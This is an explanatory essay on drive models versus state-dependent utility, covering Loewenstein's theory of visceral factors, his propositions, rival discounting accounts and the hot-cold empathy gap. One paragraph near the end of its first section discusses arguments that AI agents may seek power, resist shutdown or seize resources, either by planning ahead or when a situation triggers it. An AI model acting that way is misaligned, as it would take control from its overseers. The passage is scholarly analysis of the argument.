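# Visceral factors and state-dependent preferences as alternatives to drive models

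## Drives, preferences and the two meanings of "state"

Hunger, thirst, pain, fear and drug craving change what people and animals do, often within minutes. Psychologists have long explained such changes by drives. A drive is a tendency toward one kind of action, such as eating or fleeing. An internal condition or an outside cue triggers it, and its strength varies. Economists usually explain choice by preferences instead, and some, notably George Loewenstein, have tried to account for hunger and craving by letting preferences depend on a person's condition. The two explanations predict the same behavior in much of everyday life. They differ on whether a very hungry or frightened agent is still weighing its options, and on what an agent does about hunger and fear when it feels neither.

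### A hungry shopper

Someone who skips lunch and shops for the week's food at six in the evening might come home with four bags of potato chips and no vegetables. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes how hungry shoppers buy things they regret once the hunger passes and leave behind things they later wish they had. In *State-dependent Preferences, Projection, and Attribution Bias*, an MIT lecture, Schilbach describes a simple way to study the effect, which is to give food to a random sample of people as they enter the store and compare their purchases with everyone else's. He reports that hungry people buy more food and more junk food, and that the extra is more than they would need to fill their stomachs on leaving.

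In a drive model, the shopper's empty stomach increases her tendency to seek food, and seeing the shelves increases it further. At six o'clock, that tendency is stronger than her tendencies to save money or get home, so she reaches for the chips. The tendency subsides after dinner. She need not have compared chips with vegetables on a common scale for the model to explain her choice.

In terms of utility, a shopper likes chips more when she is hungry. She compares them with what else the money would buy and takes whichever she values more. Hunger changes how much she values the chips, but not how she chooses.

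### Preference, utility and maximization

A preference ranks one option above another. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and to maximize utility is to choose the available option with the highest number. When an option might lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an option with a 25% chance of a utility of 8 and a 75% chance of a utility of 0 has an expected utility of 2.

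In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as maximizing expected utility if there is some function u over final outcomes such that, in any decision tree (a diagram of choices and chance events), the agent follows a strategy whose expected u is at least as great as that of every other available strategy. The same function must apply to every tree.

A utility function in economics does not describe a mechanism. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, explains that economists start from a person's preferences and ask whether they meet certain consistency conditions. If they do, a utility function exists that reproduces them, and the person behaves "as if" maximizing it. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chips and chips to apples breaks the conditions, and no assignment of numbers will fit. Neuroeconomists,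 who study choice through the brain, make a stronger claim: the brain places options on one scale of value, and their positions on that scale cause the choice. Sripada defends this claim over a wide range of behavior but grants that it would be false wherever people turn out to act on condition-action rules, which pair a detected situation with a fixed response. Such a finding about hunger would be evidence against the neuroeconomists' claim, but the economists' "as if" function would still apply so long as the choices stayed consistent.

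The shopper takes chips over an apple at six and an apple over chips after dinner, so no utility function u(c) that depends only on the food can account for both choices. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) adds a second input. It writes a person's utility at a given moment as u(c, s), where c is what she consumes and s is a state that determines her tastes at the time. Consumption can include hearing a noise or owning a mug, and the state may reflect past behavior, as in addiction, or outside influences such as peer pressure. This is state-dependent utility, in which the value of an outcome c depends on a state s. Bushong's lecture slides, *Projection Bias* (2025), illustrate it with u(pie, hungry) > u(pie, full) and u(coat, cold) > u(coat, warm).

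With s in the function, the shopper's two choices no longer conflict. Hunger can enter through the weights a person puts on different qualities of food. March and Gluth (2024) found in *The Hungry Lens* that hungry people give more weight to taste, relative to health, than people who have eaten. According to the University of Hamburg (2025), 70 adults took part, each once hungry and once fed, and chose between a tastier food and a healthier one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chips score 8 for taste and 2 for health, and an apple scores 5 and 9. A fed person who weights the two qualities equally values the chips at 5 and the apple at 7. If hunger raises the weight on taste to 0.8, leaving 0.2 for health, the chips come to 6.8 and the apple to 5.8. The person now chooses the chips, although the scores and the rule for combining them have not changed.

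### Drive models

A drive model explains behavior in terms of several drives and a rule for choosing among them. In the simplest version, each drive i favors one kind of action and has an activation a_i(s), a number that varies with the agent's condition and the cues around it. An arbitration rule selects a single action based on all the activations. Under the simplest rule, the agent takes the action favored by the drive with the highest activation. If a shopper's drive to eat is at 0.7, her thrift at 0.4 and her wish to go home at 0.3, she reaches for the food. Once a meal has lowered her drive to eat to 0.1, thrift is her strongest drive and determines her action.

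Mice show something like this competition. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that mice turn from social contact toward food as their need for calories rises. Well-fed mice did the same when experimenters used light to stimulate a group of hunger-related neurons.

The difficult part of a drive model is the arbitration rule, which decides which drive the animal acts on. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* traces the difficulty back to Aristotle, who asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. A rule that always picks the strongest drive cannot resolve an exact tie, and it handles a near tie poorly. The animal takes a bite, its hunger drops just below its thirst, and it walks to the water, takes a sip and walks back.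 Real animals with several needs behave more coherently, so a workable rule needs something more, such as a bonus for continuing the current activity.

Refining the rule for choosing between needs can turn a drive model into a model of state-dependent preferences. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) describes an artificial agent with several needs. For each possible plan, the agent multiplies the strength of each need by the plan's expected effect on that need, adds up the results, and adjusts for the plan's chance of success. It then picks the motive and plan with the highest score. Although the paper uses the vocabulary of needs and motives, this calculation is close to expected utility with weights that depend on the agent's state. A model is therefore a drive model only if its agent maximizes no single quantity, whatever vocabulary it is described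 in.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built two kinds of agent for the same task. Each moved around a grid containing four resources while four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, fell with every step. One agent had a single neural network, trained on a single reward computed from the shortfalls in all four levels. The other had a separate network for each level, each trained on its own reward. This second agent added up the four networks' values for each possible move and, apart from occasional random moves, took the move with the highest total.

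The single-reward agent shows how a drive can be part of a utility function. The agent's reward for each step is the amount by which the step reduces its drive. With Dulberg and colleagues' settings, the drive for one need taken alone equals the square of its shortfall. A unit of food is then worth 7 to an agent four units short (16 minus 9) but only 1 to an agent one unit short, so its value depends on the state, as in u(c, s).

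The four-network agent is harder to classify, because it adds up its networks' values for each move and picks the move with the largest total, which also looks like maximization. But each network learns to value a move as if its own need would govern every later move. The total is therefore a compromise about the next move, and it need not equal the value of any course of action the agent will follow. The agent still needed almost no deliberate random exploration to learn the task. When the experimenters held one level at an abnormal value, it kept the other three steady, while the single-network agent did not clearly recover.

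### The agent's condition and the state of the world

The letter s stands for two different things. In the shopper's case, it is her internal state when she chooses. She usually knows this state because she can feel, for example, that she is hungry. In decision theory, s is a state of the world, which is one way that things might turn out, and the agent does not yet know which one will occur. Economists use the term "state-dependent utility" in both cases.

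Health insurance is the standard example of the second use, since people buy it before they know whether they will fall ill. *State-Dependent Utility and Insurance Purchase Decisions* restates the textbook result that full insurance is best under simplified conditions, including preferences that do not vary with health. Suppose a worker has $50,000 and a 10 percent chance of an illness costing $20,000, and an insurer charges a fair price of ten cents per dollar of cover. If money is equally useful in sickness and in health, the worker should insure the whole loss, which leaves $48,000 either way.

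Suppose that illness makes money less useful, because the worker can no longer travel or eat out. Let the utility of spending x be ln x in health and 0.8 ln x in illness. Expected utility is highest with cover of only about $10,200, which leaves roughly $49,000 in health and $39,200 in illness. If illness instead made money more useful, say because the worker needed to pay for help at home, the worker would want more than full cover. In both cases the worker chooses while healthy and assigns a probability to each possible state.

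Both meanings of "state" can apply to the same condition. Illness is a state of the body and also one way the year might turn out. Hunger is similar, since a person who has just eaten can be unsure how hungry she will be on Thursday. In his lecture, Schilbach calls future conditions such as hunger "states of the world", which is defensible but makes it easy to lose track of whether the chooser is in the state or only expects it.

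The weekly shop involves both meanings of "state". Suppose a bag of chips on Thursday will be worth 10 to a shopper if she is hungry then and 2 if she is not, the chance that she will be hungry is one in four, and the same money would buy other things worth 5. The expected utility of the chips is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should not buy them. Her hunger while shopping is a good reason to buy a sandwich for the trip home, but it should affect her decision about Thursday's chips only if it helps predict whether she will be hungry on Thursday.

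State-dependent utility alone therefore does not explain the overfull cart. Loewenstein and colleagues keep the utility function and add a forecasting error, in which the shopper acts as if her later taste for food will reflect her present hunger. A drive theorist can explain the cart without a forecast, by saying that food was in sight and the drive to eat was strong.

### What is in dispute

Loewenstein took a position between drive theory and decision theory. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) groups hunger, pain, emotions and cravings as "visceral factors", conditions that feel good or bad in themselves and also change how desirable other things are. He concedes that one could formally treat them as inputs into tastes, but he keeps them separate because combining them would hide real differences. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant whatever one's tastes, and it comes and goes with circumstances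 in a way that tastes do not. In his view, decision theory works best for "cool" choices, and the older drive theories of Freud and the behaviorists better explain "hot" ones. For example, drivers who fall asleep at the wheel do not decide to do so. But he also thought that behaviorism had declined because it could not explain deliberate action, and he set out to express visceral influences in the language of decision theory.

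The disagreement matters in practice mainly for what an agent does outside the hot state. If the shopper has one stable utility function u(c, s), then even after a large breakfast she places a high value on having food when she is hungry, so she packs a sandwich for the evening or eats before she goes to the store. An agent governed by a drive to eat that is inactive after breakfast will do neither, unless another drive favors doing so.

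An intermediate case is easy to miss in the notation u(c, s). A shopper might maximize at every moment, but by the tastes of that moment. While hungry, she plans the entire week by her hungry tastes, and after dinner she wants to return half of what she bought. No single ranking covers both choices. Tarsney's definition would exclude her but admit the shopper who packs the sandwich, provided that the outcomes being ranked include the state in which she eats. All of these possibilities predict that hunger changes choices, so showing that it does cannot distinguish them. More useful evidence comes from what people do before they become hungry, and from whether a higher price still deters them once they are.

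The same question matters for a prominent argument about artificial agents, which holds that advanced AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue them. He notes that many arguments from the first claim to the second assume agents that optimize goals, often as expected-utility maximizers, and that this may not be obvious, though his own objections lie elsewhere. Tarsney, who defends part of the argument, makes the assumption explicitly and calls it substantive but standard in AI safety research. An agent with a stable state-dependent utility function satisfies the assumption and could have reason to gather resources in one state for use in another. An agent that acts on a drive only when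 a situation triggers it might resist shutdown or seize resources in that situation and make no preparations at any other time. A triggered action can still do serious harm, but the fact that power would be useful to such an agent does not imply that the agent is already seeking it.

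## Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors

Loewenstein proposed his theory in 1996 to explain why people knowingly act against their own interest. One of his cases is Charlie T, a former heroin addict who felt a craving after a long time off the drug and rushed out of his house to find some, even though he knew at the time that it would be a disaster for him. Loewenstein thinks ordinary life is full of milder versions of this, and that hunger, pain, anger and fear produce them in much the same way as craving.

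In Loewenstein's account, behavior depends heavily on how strong the feeling is. Someone who is slightly sleepy leaves work early, which is sensible. Someone sleepier stays in bed past the alarm, regrets it, and puts the clock on the far side of the room the next night. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel. Loewenstein places what people call irrational behavior in the middle of this range, where they still believe they are choosing but recognize that they are choosing badly.

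### Visceral factors and tastes

Anger has both defining features of a visceral factor. It usually feels bad in itself, and it changes what a person wants by increasing the taste for aggression. In *A Visceral Account of Addiction* (1999), a later chapter applying the theory to drugs, Loewenstein adds that every visceral factor belongs to a regulatory mechanism that survival depends on. He says each also has its disorders, such as phobias for fear, overeating for hunger, and addiction for craving.

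Loewenstein lists four differences between visceral factors and tastes. First, a change in hunger makes a person better or worse off even if she consumes the same things, but whether she would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question. Second, hunger changes with outside circumstances, such as the time since her last meal, without changing her lasting dispositions, while a change in tastes comes from slow experience and reflection and tends to last. Third, visceral factors change faster than tastes. Fourth, hunger and sleepiness depend on chemical regulation in the brain, while tastes depend on information about goods stored there.

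The brain evidence is thin. Loewenstein notes that the drug fluoxetine seems to help with overeating, compulsive shopping, phobias and addictions, and suggests that they may share a common chemistry. But a drug can help with several disorders through different mechanisms. He also acknowledges that visceral factors and tastes influence each other. A taste for barbecued chicken may be why its smell makes someone hungry, and eating it while hungry strengthens the taste.

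Loewenstein concedes that, despite these four differences, an economist can still treat hunger as an input into tastes. Distinguishing visceral factors from tastes doesn't help predict a single purchase, since u(c, s) works equally well whether s stands for a taste or a feeling. The distinction matters more when a person can act on the state itself, because she has an obvious reason to end her hunger or pain but no comparable reason to get rid of her liking for jazz.

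Others have objected that the category is too broad. Levine (2001), in *The Significance of Visceral Phenomena and Emotions in Decision-Making in Economic Analysis*, cites the philosopher Jon Elster's point that beliefs trigger emotions but generally not hunger or drowsiness, and that emotions are about something. For example, a person is angry at someone for something she thinks he did. Levine concludes that neither "emotion" nor "visceral factor" should be used as a general term that includes the other. In practice, an experimenter can induce hunger by withholding food for six hours, but to induce anger she has to change what the subject believes, and decision theory already treats beliefs separately.

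### The two equations

Having declined to call hunger a taste, Loewenstein nonetheless writes it into a utility function. A person's total utility from a plan of consumption over time is

U = Σ_t u(x_t1, …, x_tn, α_t1, …, α_tm, t)   (1)

Here x_t1 to x_tn are the amounts of n goods that she consumes at time t, and α_t1 to α_tm are the levels of m visceral factors at that time. Equation (1) is the state-dependent utility u(c, s) of the previous section, with x for c and α for s, summed over all periods. In an experiment, α might be hours without food or the presence of food in the room. The equation lets every factor affect the value of every good consumed in the same period.

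In many cases a factor bears on only one good, and a simpler form will do:

U = Σ_t u(v_1(x_t1, α_t1, t), …, v_n(x_tn, α_tn, t))   (2)

Each v_i gives the value of one kind of consumption, which depends on the amount consumed, the strength of the corresponding visceral factor and how long the person must wait. If good 1 is food, v_1 gives the value of a particular meal at a particular level of hunger. The outer function u combines these values and determines, for instance, whether the person would rather dine out or go dancing. Loewenstein wanted to distinguish stable tastes from fluctuating visceral factors such as hunger, and the notation does this by representing tastes in u and hunger in v_1.

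Equation (2) is too simple for some of Loewenstein's examples. He writes that physical pain makes painkillers, food and sex all more attractive. In the simple version of equation (2), pain directly affects only one of them, so that example needs equation (1).

Each factor has a natural zero level, α⁰, at which going without the good neither helps nor harms the person, so v(0, α⁰, t) = 0. For hunger, this is the level at which a person is no worse off for missing a meal. Above that level, hunger usually makes a substantial meal better and missing one worse.

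Loewenstein then adds a desired value v^d, which ordinary utility theory does not have. This is the value that a person regards as being in her interest, whereas the actual value v is the value her behavior implies. Only v determines what she does. When Charlie T ran out of the house, his actual value for heroin was enormous, though his desired value was presumably negative.

### Propositions 1 to 4

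Loewenstein calls his claims "propositions" to mark them as tentative. An invented example shows how the first four work. Hunger runs from 0, its natural zero, to 10. A person acts as if a meal available now were worth its desired value multiplied by 1 + (hunger ÷ 10), and she values later meals at exactly their desired value.

Proposition 1 is that the gap between actual and desired value grows with the strength of the visceral factor felt now. Suppose a person places the same desired value, 10, on a full dinner when she is barely hungry (level 2) and on a sandwich when she is ravenous (level 8). With the food in front of her, she acts as if the dinner were worth 12 and the sandwich 18. In symbols, if α′ > α > α⁰ and v^d(x′, α′, 0) = v^d(x, α, 0), then v(x′, α′, 0) > v(x, α, 0), where the final 0 in each bracket means no delay.

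Under proposition 2, the gap nearly disappears for factors that a person will feel only later. When she plans tomorrow's food, the dinner and the sandwich both count for about 10, however hungry she expects to be. This is why people readily put an alarm clock out of reach in the evening, and why a shopper who has just had lunch passes by the sweets she will crave at night.

Under Proposition 3, increasing hunger by the same amount now and later raises the actual value of an immediate meal more than that of a later one. Suppose that the desired value of a small meal rises from 10 at hunger 2 to 15 at hunger 8, and that of a larger meal rises from 12 to 18.

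| Hunger, today and tomorrow | Small meal now | Larger meal tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 15 × 1.8 = 27 | 18 |

She is indifferent between the small meal today and the larger meal tomorrow when her hunger is at 2, but she takes the small meal when it is at 8, even though she will be just as hungry tomorrow and the larger meal is still worth a fifth more by her own standards.

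Proposition 4 concerns how present hunger affects decisions about a time when the hunger will have passed. Loewenstein expects the effect to be mild. Food for Thursday with a desired value of 10 might seem worth 11 to someone shopping on an empty stomach. Similarly, people who are ill cancel appointments for later in the week and then feel well the next day. Equation (2) cannot represent this effect because it makes the value of Thursday's food depend only on Thursday's hunger, so Loewenstein adds today's level of the factor as another input to v. He thought the effect minor compared with the others, but the later model of projection bias is built on it. His remaining three propositions concern how people predict and remember their own visceral states and judge those of others.

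### How attention narrows

The propositions rest on the claim that as a visceral factor intensifies, it draws attention and motivation toward the goods associated with it, and other goods lose their value. Loewenstein cites reports that cocaine users on a binge stop caring about food, sleep, money, family and survival. In economic terms, they would trade a unit of any other good for a vanishingly small amount of cocaine.

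A visceral factor also narrows attention toward the present, but only for the good associated with it. A hungry person will trade a larger meal tomorrow for a smaller one now. Loewenstein expects her to choose between money now and money later as a well-fed person would, provided the money cannot buy food. He suggests that the same might be true of her choice between food tomorrow and food the day after. These specific predictions are the part of the theory most open to refutation.

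Finally, visceral factors narrow people's attention to themselves. People who are hungry, in pain or craving a drug tend to become selfish, which is one reason interrogators have used hunger and sleeplessness to make prisoners betray their friends. Loewenstein also repeats a friend's story of a transatlantic flight that suddenly dived. Only about half the oxygen masks dropped, and passengers fought over them. He thinks even passengers who grabbed at a neighbor's child's mask probably knew they were violating their own moral codes. That is a guess, and the evidence for this narrowing is much weaker than for the other two.

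### The rival explanation from discounting

Economists already had an explanation for impulsive behavior, which is that people discount the future unevenly. In the version that Loewenstein sets out, utility over three periods is

U = u(x_0) + γδu(x_1) + γδ²u(x_2)

where δ is an ordinary discount factor and γ, which is less than 1, is an extra penalty on everything that is not immediate. Take rewards worth 10 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, with δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.6. On Sunday both rewards are in the future, so γ reduces both and makes no difference to the comparison. Tuesday's reward counts for 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 against 10, and the person plans to wait. On Monday she compares 10 now with 12 × 0.95 × 0.6, which is about 6.8, and takes the 10.

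The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s for a smooth discount curve. *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses* (Ainslie, 2010) gives the present value of a reward as V/(1 + kD), where V is its value if immediate, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a reward of 12 arrives one day after a reward of 10. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers the 12 when both are far off, and switches to the 10 four days before it arrives. Pigeons and people both show this reversal. College students chose a short, immediate respite from an irritating noise over a longer, later one, but reversed their preference when experimenters made them wait 15 seconds more for either.

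Loewenstein raises two difficulties for any such theory. It treats all goods alike, but people are impulsive mainly about food, drink, sex, drugs and whatever they want to do when angry or afraid. It also makes delay the only thing that matters, although other kinds of closeness tempt people too. Cookie shops vent baking smells into shopping malls to tempt customers, though the smell doesn't make the cookies available any sooner. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, mention a company that sells businesses the scent of glazed donuts for the same purpose. On the visceral account, an immediate reward is tempting only if its closeness arouses hunger, desire or some other visceral factor, and a smell can do that as well as a short delay can.

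Loewenstein cites a 1984 study of childbirth by Jay Christensen-Szalanski as evidence. Expectant women made a non-binding decision about whether to have anesthesia, and a majority decided against it. After labor and its pain began, most of them changed their minds, including women who had given birth before. Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversals by hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein replies that discounting should have led at least some women to switch as the birth approached, but that none did before labor started.

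That reply is effective against the smooth curve, on which preferences can switch days in advance, but not against the formula with γ, which Loewenstein presents as the standard one. In that formula, the whole penalty for delay falls between now and later, so a woman with those preferences would also decline anesthesia until the pain was present and then ask for it. The finding that experienced mothers also reversed their preferences is harder to reconcile with the view that women reverse because they learn how much labor hurts.

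Walter Mischel's experiments with children are a better test of the theories. An experimenter left a child alone in a room with a bell. If the child waited until the experimenter came back, the child got the better of two prizes. Ringing the bell brought the experimenter back early, but the child then got only the lesser prize. Children found it harder to wait when either prize was in the room. They waited longer if they had a photograph of the better prize instead, were told to ignore the candy, or thought of chocolate bars as little brown logs. Loewenstein says that discounting theories predict that seeing the better prize would help children wait. Strictly, they predict no effect, since seeing a prize doesn't make it larger or bring it sooner. Either way, the result counts against them. It fits an account in which the sight and smell of candy make children hungrier for candy in general,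 while a photograph reminds them of the benefit of waiting without making them hungrier.

The visceral account explains some of the evidence for discounting poorly. Ainslie describes experiments in which people reversed their preferences over cash prizes, including some where even the earlier payment was at least a month away. A check due next month seems unlikely to arouse hunger or craving. Loewenstein cites animal research in which expecting a reward set off an appetite-like state in the brain, but those rewards were imminent. The two theories seem to explain overlapping sets of cases. People seem to overweight the near future in general, and to feel a further surge of desire when something arouses a visceral factor.

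Brain imaging has not settled the matter. In 2004, McClure and colleagues found that certain limbic regions responded when students could get gift certificates the same day, but not when they had to wait two weeks or more. They inferred that a cue such as a smell might affect choice in the same way as immediacy. Ainslie observes that an internet gift certificate is an odd example of a visceral reward. He, Monterosso and London found activity in the same regions when smokers deprived of cigarettes faced the prospect of puffs at least a week away.

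### Ainslie's objection

Loewenstein uses conditioning to explain why a recovering addict who sees a television program about drugs may suddenly want them badly, even though the program has not made them any easier to get. A cue that once accompanied the drug now arouses an appetite for it. Ainslie objects that, in laboratory studies, conditioned responses closely follow the real prospect of a reward. Craving for cigarettes in response to cues depends heavily on whether the smoker can take a puff within the next minute. Opiate addicts in programs that permit the drug only on certain days report no craving on the other days, and observant Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath reportedly do not crave cigarettes then. If appetite follows the prospect of consuming, a mere reminder should arouse very little of it.

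He admits that his own theory has the same gap, since under hyperbolic discounting, too, a reward should not gain value unless it becomes closer or more probable. He proposes a feedback loop to fill the gap. Seeing the program makes the addict think a lapse is slightly more likely. Expecting to lapse increases the craving, which makes a lapse even more likely.

With ordinary conditioning the loop soon dies out. If each rise in craving causes a further rise 0.3 times as large, the total is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.4 times the first rise, so the craving does not explode. Ainslie therefore proposes that appetite is a behavior that reward reinforces, like a dog's begging. It grows because growth is sometimes rewarded, when it breaks down the person's resolve, and it can exceed what an accurate forecast of the reward would justify. On this view craving should be worst for people whose resolve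 is weak to moderate, because a person who never resists keeps the appetite satisfied, and the appetite of a person certain to abstain has no chance of being rewarded.

Loewenstein could reply that his equations take the level of craving as given. They describe how a strong craving affects choice, and would be just as true if Ainslie were right about where cravings come from. Loewenstein also allows that expecting a reward soon can itself arouse appetite, which would help to explain why craving is low on the Sabbath. But a theory that takes craving as given cannot predict when craving will occur, which is most of what one wants to know about relapse.

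Ainslie's second objection is about learning. People nearly always take a drug while craving it, so they should come to remember it as having the value it has during craving, and want it consistently, without sudden changes of mind. The reply to this objection is stronger, because under proposition 2 people give little weight to visceral factors they do not feel now, however often they have felt them before. The mothers who declined anesthesia a second time are an example. Ainslie himself suggests that addicts avoid rehearsing the situation for fear of setting off the appetite.

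### What choices can test

Proposition 1 compares what people do with what they think they should do, but choices reveal only what they do. An observer who sees a woman eat a second dessert cannot tell whether she overvalues it or just likes dessert. One could ask her, or look at the plans she made before she was hungry, which by proposition 2 should be close to her desired values. But a researcher who uses those plans to measure desired value is assuming proposition 2, and so cannot test it with the same data.

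The calm plan also may not deserve the name "desired". Loewenstein writes that when a factor lies in the future, people are free to give it whatever weight they think appropriate, and that the women in the childbirth study were rather cavalier about their own future pain. If so, their earlier decision was the less informed one, and the request for anesthesia may have corrected a mistake. Charlie T, by contrast, condemned what he was doing while he did it. For the theory to work, "desired value" must mean that kind of judgment, made during the hot state, but most of the evidence consists of judgments made at other times.

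Proposition 3 avoids the problem, as Loewenstein points out, because it refers only to choices. An experimenter can offer a small meal now or a larger one later, vary how hungry people are at both times, and see whether hunger makes them more likely to choose the small one. Hunger could also have this effect for another reason. If a small meal removes most of a hungry person's discomfort, hunger may simply make extra food matter less relative to having some. The experimenter can test this by delaying both meals by a day. In the earlier example, the hungry person then compares 15 with 18 and chooses the larger meal, as she would with mild hunger. If she still chose the smaller one, the cause would be how she values the meal sizes, not the fact that the small meal was available immediately.

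Direct evidence on craving comes from a 2002 paper by Giordano, Bickel, Loewenstein and others, who found that mild opioid deprivation made opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin more steeply, as proposition 3 implies. The outpatients also discounted delayed money more steeply, which fits less well with the claim that the narrowing toward the present is specific to the associated good. However, money can buy heroin, and Loewenstein had made an exception for money that can buy what the person craves.

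### Behavior that nobody chooses

Toward the end of the 1996 paper, Loewenstein goes further and writes that much behavior is not volitional, or only partly so, even when people deliberate a good deal. One of his examples, from the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, is a patient who had gained more than a hundred pounds since brain surgery. When an examiner asked whether she was hungry, she said no, and she turned down a steak. A few minutes later she saw other patients at lunch, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. She gave the same answers when she was called back and questioned again.

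The case shows that a person can eat without reporting hunger. It also fits awkwardly with Loewenstein's definition, since a visceral factor is supposed to feel good or bad and this patient reported no feeling of hunger. Her state looks more like a drive in the older sense, a tendency to eat that the sight of food triggered.

Loewenstein's notation can represent claims of this kind but does not explain the behavior they describe. He defines actual value as the value that a person's behavior implies, so anything she does has one, including falling asleep at the wheel. The equation can assign sleep an enormous value for the driver at that moment, but this does not explain the accident, because she did not weigh sleeping against staying alive and choose to sleep. If she had been choosing, a large enough reward or penalty would have made a difference. Value also fails to explain why, in Loewenstein's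 example, Olympic speed skaters slow down despite overwhelming incentives.

Loewenstein took the same position in *Emotions in Economic Theory and Economic Behavior* (2000), a short paper addressed to economists. Levine quotes its conclusion that calling behavior driven by visceral factors a decision "stretches the meaning of the term." Loewenstein also argues that these feelings are useful, since a person who felt no hunger might eat too little and one who felt no pain might injure herself. Levine gives the economist's stock answer that anything consistent with utility maximization is by definition consistent with self-interest. This answer protects the theory by making it unfalsifiable. Levine also exempts addiction from it, which concedes the case Loewenstein cared about most.

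Rick and Loewenstein distinguish the emotions people expect an outcome to bring from those they feel while choosing. Expected emotions fit easily into the economist's model, since a person can prefer one restaurant because she thinks she will be happier there. Emotions felt while choosing are harder to fit in, especially when their source has nothing to do with the decision.

The distinction weakens one of Loewenstein's own examples. His 1996 paper cites surveys about littering in Oklahoma City, where adding shame and embarrassment to a statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from about 8 percent to 27 percent. But the surveys asked people how guilty they would feel if they littered. That guilt is an expected emotion, which a conventional utility function can include.

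Loewenstein rejects the idea, which other economists had developed into formal models, that a second, short-sighted self chooses the behavior a person does not choose. When people who sleep in are being far-sighted, they make a policy of putting the alarm clock across the room, but they rarely disable the next day's alarm to help tomorrow's sluggish self. Impulsive behavior thus shows little coordination over time, as one would expect if it came from surges of feeling that involve no planning.

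Loewenstein's later work moved further from a single utility function. *Neuroeconomics* (2005), written with Colin Camerer and Drazen Prelec, describes the brain as several interacting systems, in which controlled processes interrupt automatic ones. This account is close to a drive model and, as drive models always have, needs to explain what determines which system prevails.

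## How people mispredict their own hunger, craving and fear

Loewenstein's last three propositions describe what he and others call the hot-cold empathy gap. A person is in a hot state when visceral factors are strong and in a cold state when they are not. In either state, she misjudges how she would value things or act in the other.

In the best-known errors, people in a cold state mispredict what they will do in a hot one, as when someone finishes a huge dinner, says she will skip breakfast, and then eats her usual breakfast. Read and van Leeuwen also describe errors in the other direction. Very hungry people order more than they can eat, and some marriages fail because two people in love could not imagine life after their passion faded. These errors may be less familiar because people spend little time in hot states and rarely make plans while in them.

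### Propositions 5 to 7

Proposition 5 is that people underestimate the effect of visceral factors on their own future behavior. Suppose a woman who has just had lunch predicts that she would pay $12 for either a full dinner when slightly hungry or a sandwich when ravenous. According to the proposition, she will pay more for the sandwich when ravenous than for the dinner when slightly hungry. In Loewenstein's symbols, α is the level of the visceral factor, v̂ is the value she predicts, and v is the actual value. With x as the dinner and x′ as the sandwich, if α′ > α > α⁰ and v̂(x′, α′, 0) = v̂(x, α, 0), then v(x′, α′, 0) > v(x, α, 0).

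Proposition 2 sounds similar but has nearly the opposite effect on planning. It explains why people readily put the alarm clock out of reach, whereas a woman who doesn't expect grogginess to keep her in bed sees no need to move hers.

Visceral factors are hard to predict partly because they are erratic. But a smoker who knows she will want a cigarette at a bar may still underestimate how hard it will be to refuse one. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, a substantial majority of subjects obeyed orders to give what they believed were powerful electric shocks. Loewenstein cites a follow-up in which researchers told new subjects about this result and asked what they would have done. Most thought they would have refused. This is weak evidence for proposition 5, that people underestimate how visceral factors will affect their own behavior, since people who think themselves better than average would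 give the same answer.

Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto tested misprediction more directly in an experiment on curiosity. They offered people a choice between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. People who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who had already tried the questions and become curious.

According to Proposition 6, people forget over time how strongly a feeling influenced them, so their past behavior comes to puzzle them. In a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley, 59 percent of respondents could recall something of how a past pain had felt and 41 percent could not, and none reported feeling the pain again as they remembered it. Studies of women's memories of childbirth pain are evenly divided between findings of accurate recall and findings of underestimation. People therefore seem unable to bring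 a pain back at will, but it is less clear that they forget how bad it was. Loewenstein also repeats a report, from interviews with victims of Stalin's terror, that some had betrayed friends after interrogators kept them awake or made them stand for hours. The memory may have haunted them more because these methods later seemed too mild to explain the betrayal.

Later experiments suggest that a person's present state strongly affects how they explain past behavior. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that fatigued people attributed past behavior mainly to visceral influences, while rested people attributed it mainly to other causes. This happened whether they were judging themselves or someone else, and telling them to correct for their present state did not help. If the passage of time alone made people give tiredness less weight, becoming tired again would not make them give it more.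 But the comparison doesn't establish which group was right, since a tired person may blame fatigue for too much.

If forgetting is the problem, vivid reminders should change behavior. The AIDS researcher Ron Gold asked gay men to recall an occasion when they had had unprotected sex, how they had justified it to themselves at the time, and how reasonable those justifications seemed now. Of these men, 17 percent later had unprotected anal intercourse two or more times, compared with 41 percent of men who saw educational posters and 42 percent of a control group. But Gold's questions also led the men to criticize their justifications, which might have changed their behavior even without improving their memory.

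Proposition 7 applies the other six to relations between people. Loewenstein had sympathized with a friend over his back trouble, but he felt deeply for the friend only after hurting his own back in the garden. People also attribute feelings to someone who lacks them. When Edward Gibson, a vaudeville performer who felt no pain, invited a man from the audience to stick 50 or 60 pins into him, spectators instinctively imagined the pain.

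### The formula for simple projection bias

Loewenstein and colleagues turned the empathy gap into a formula that economists could add to a standard model. A person now in state s′ predicts the utility she will get from consuming c in a future state s:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

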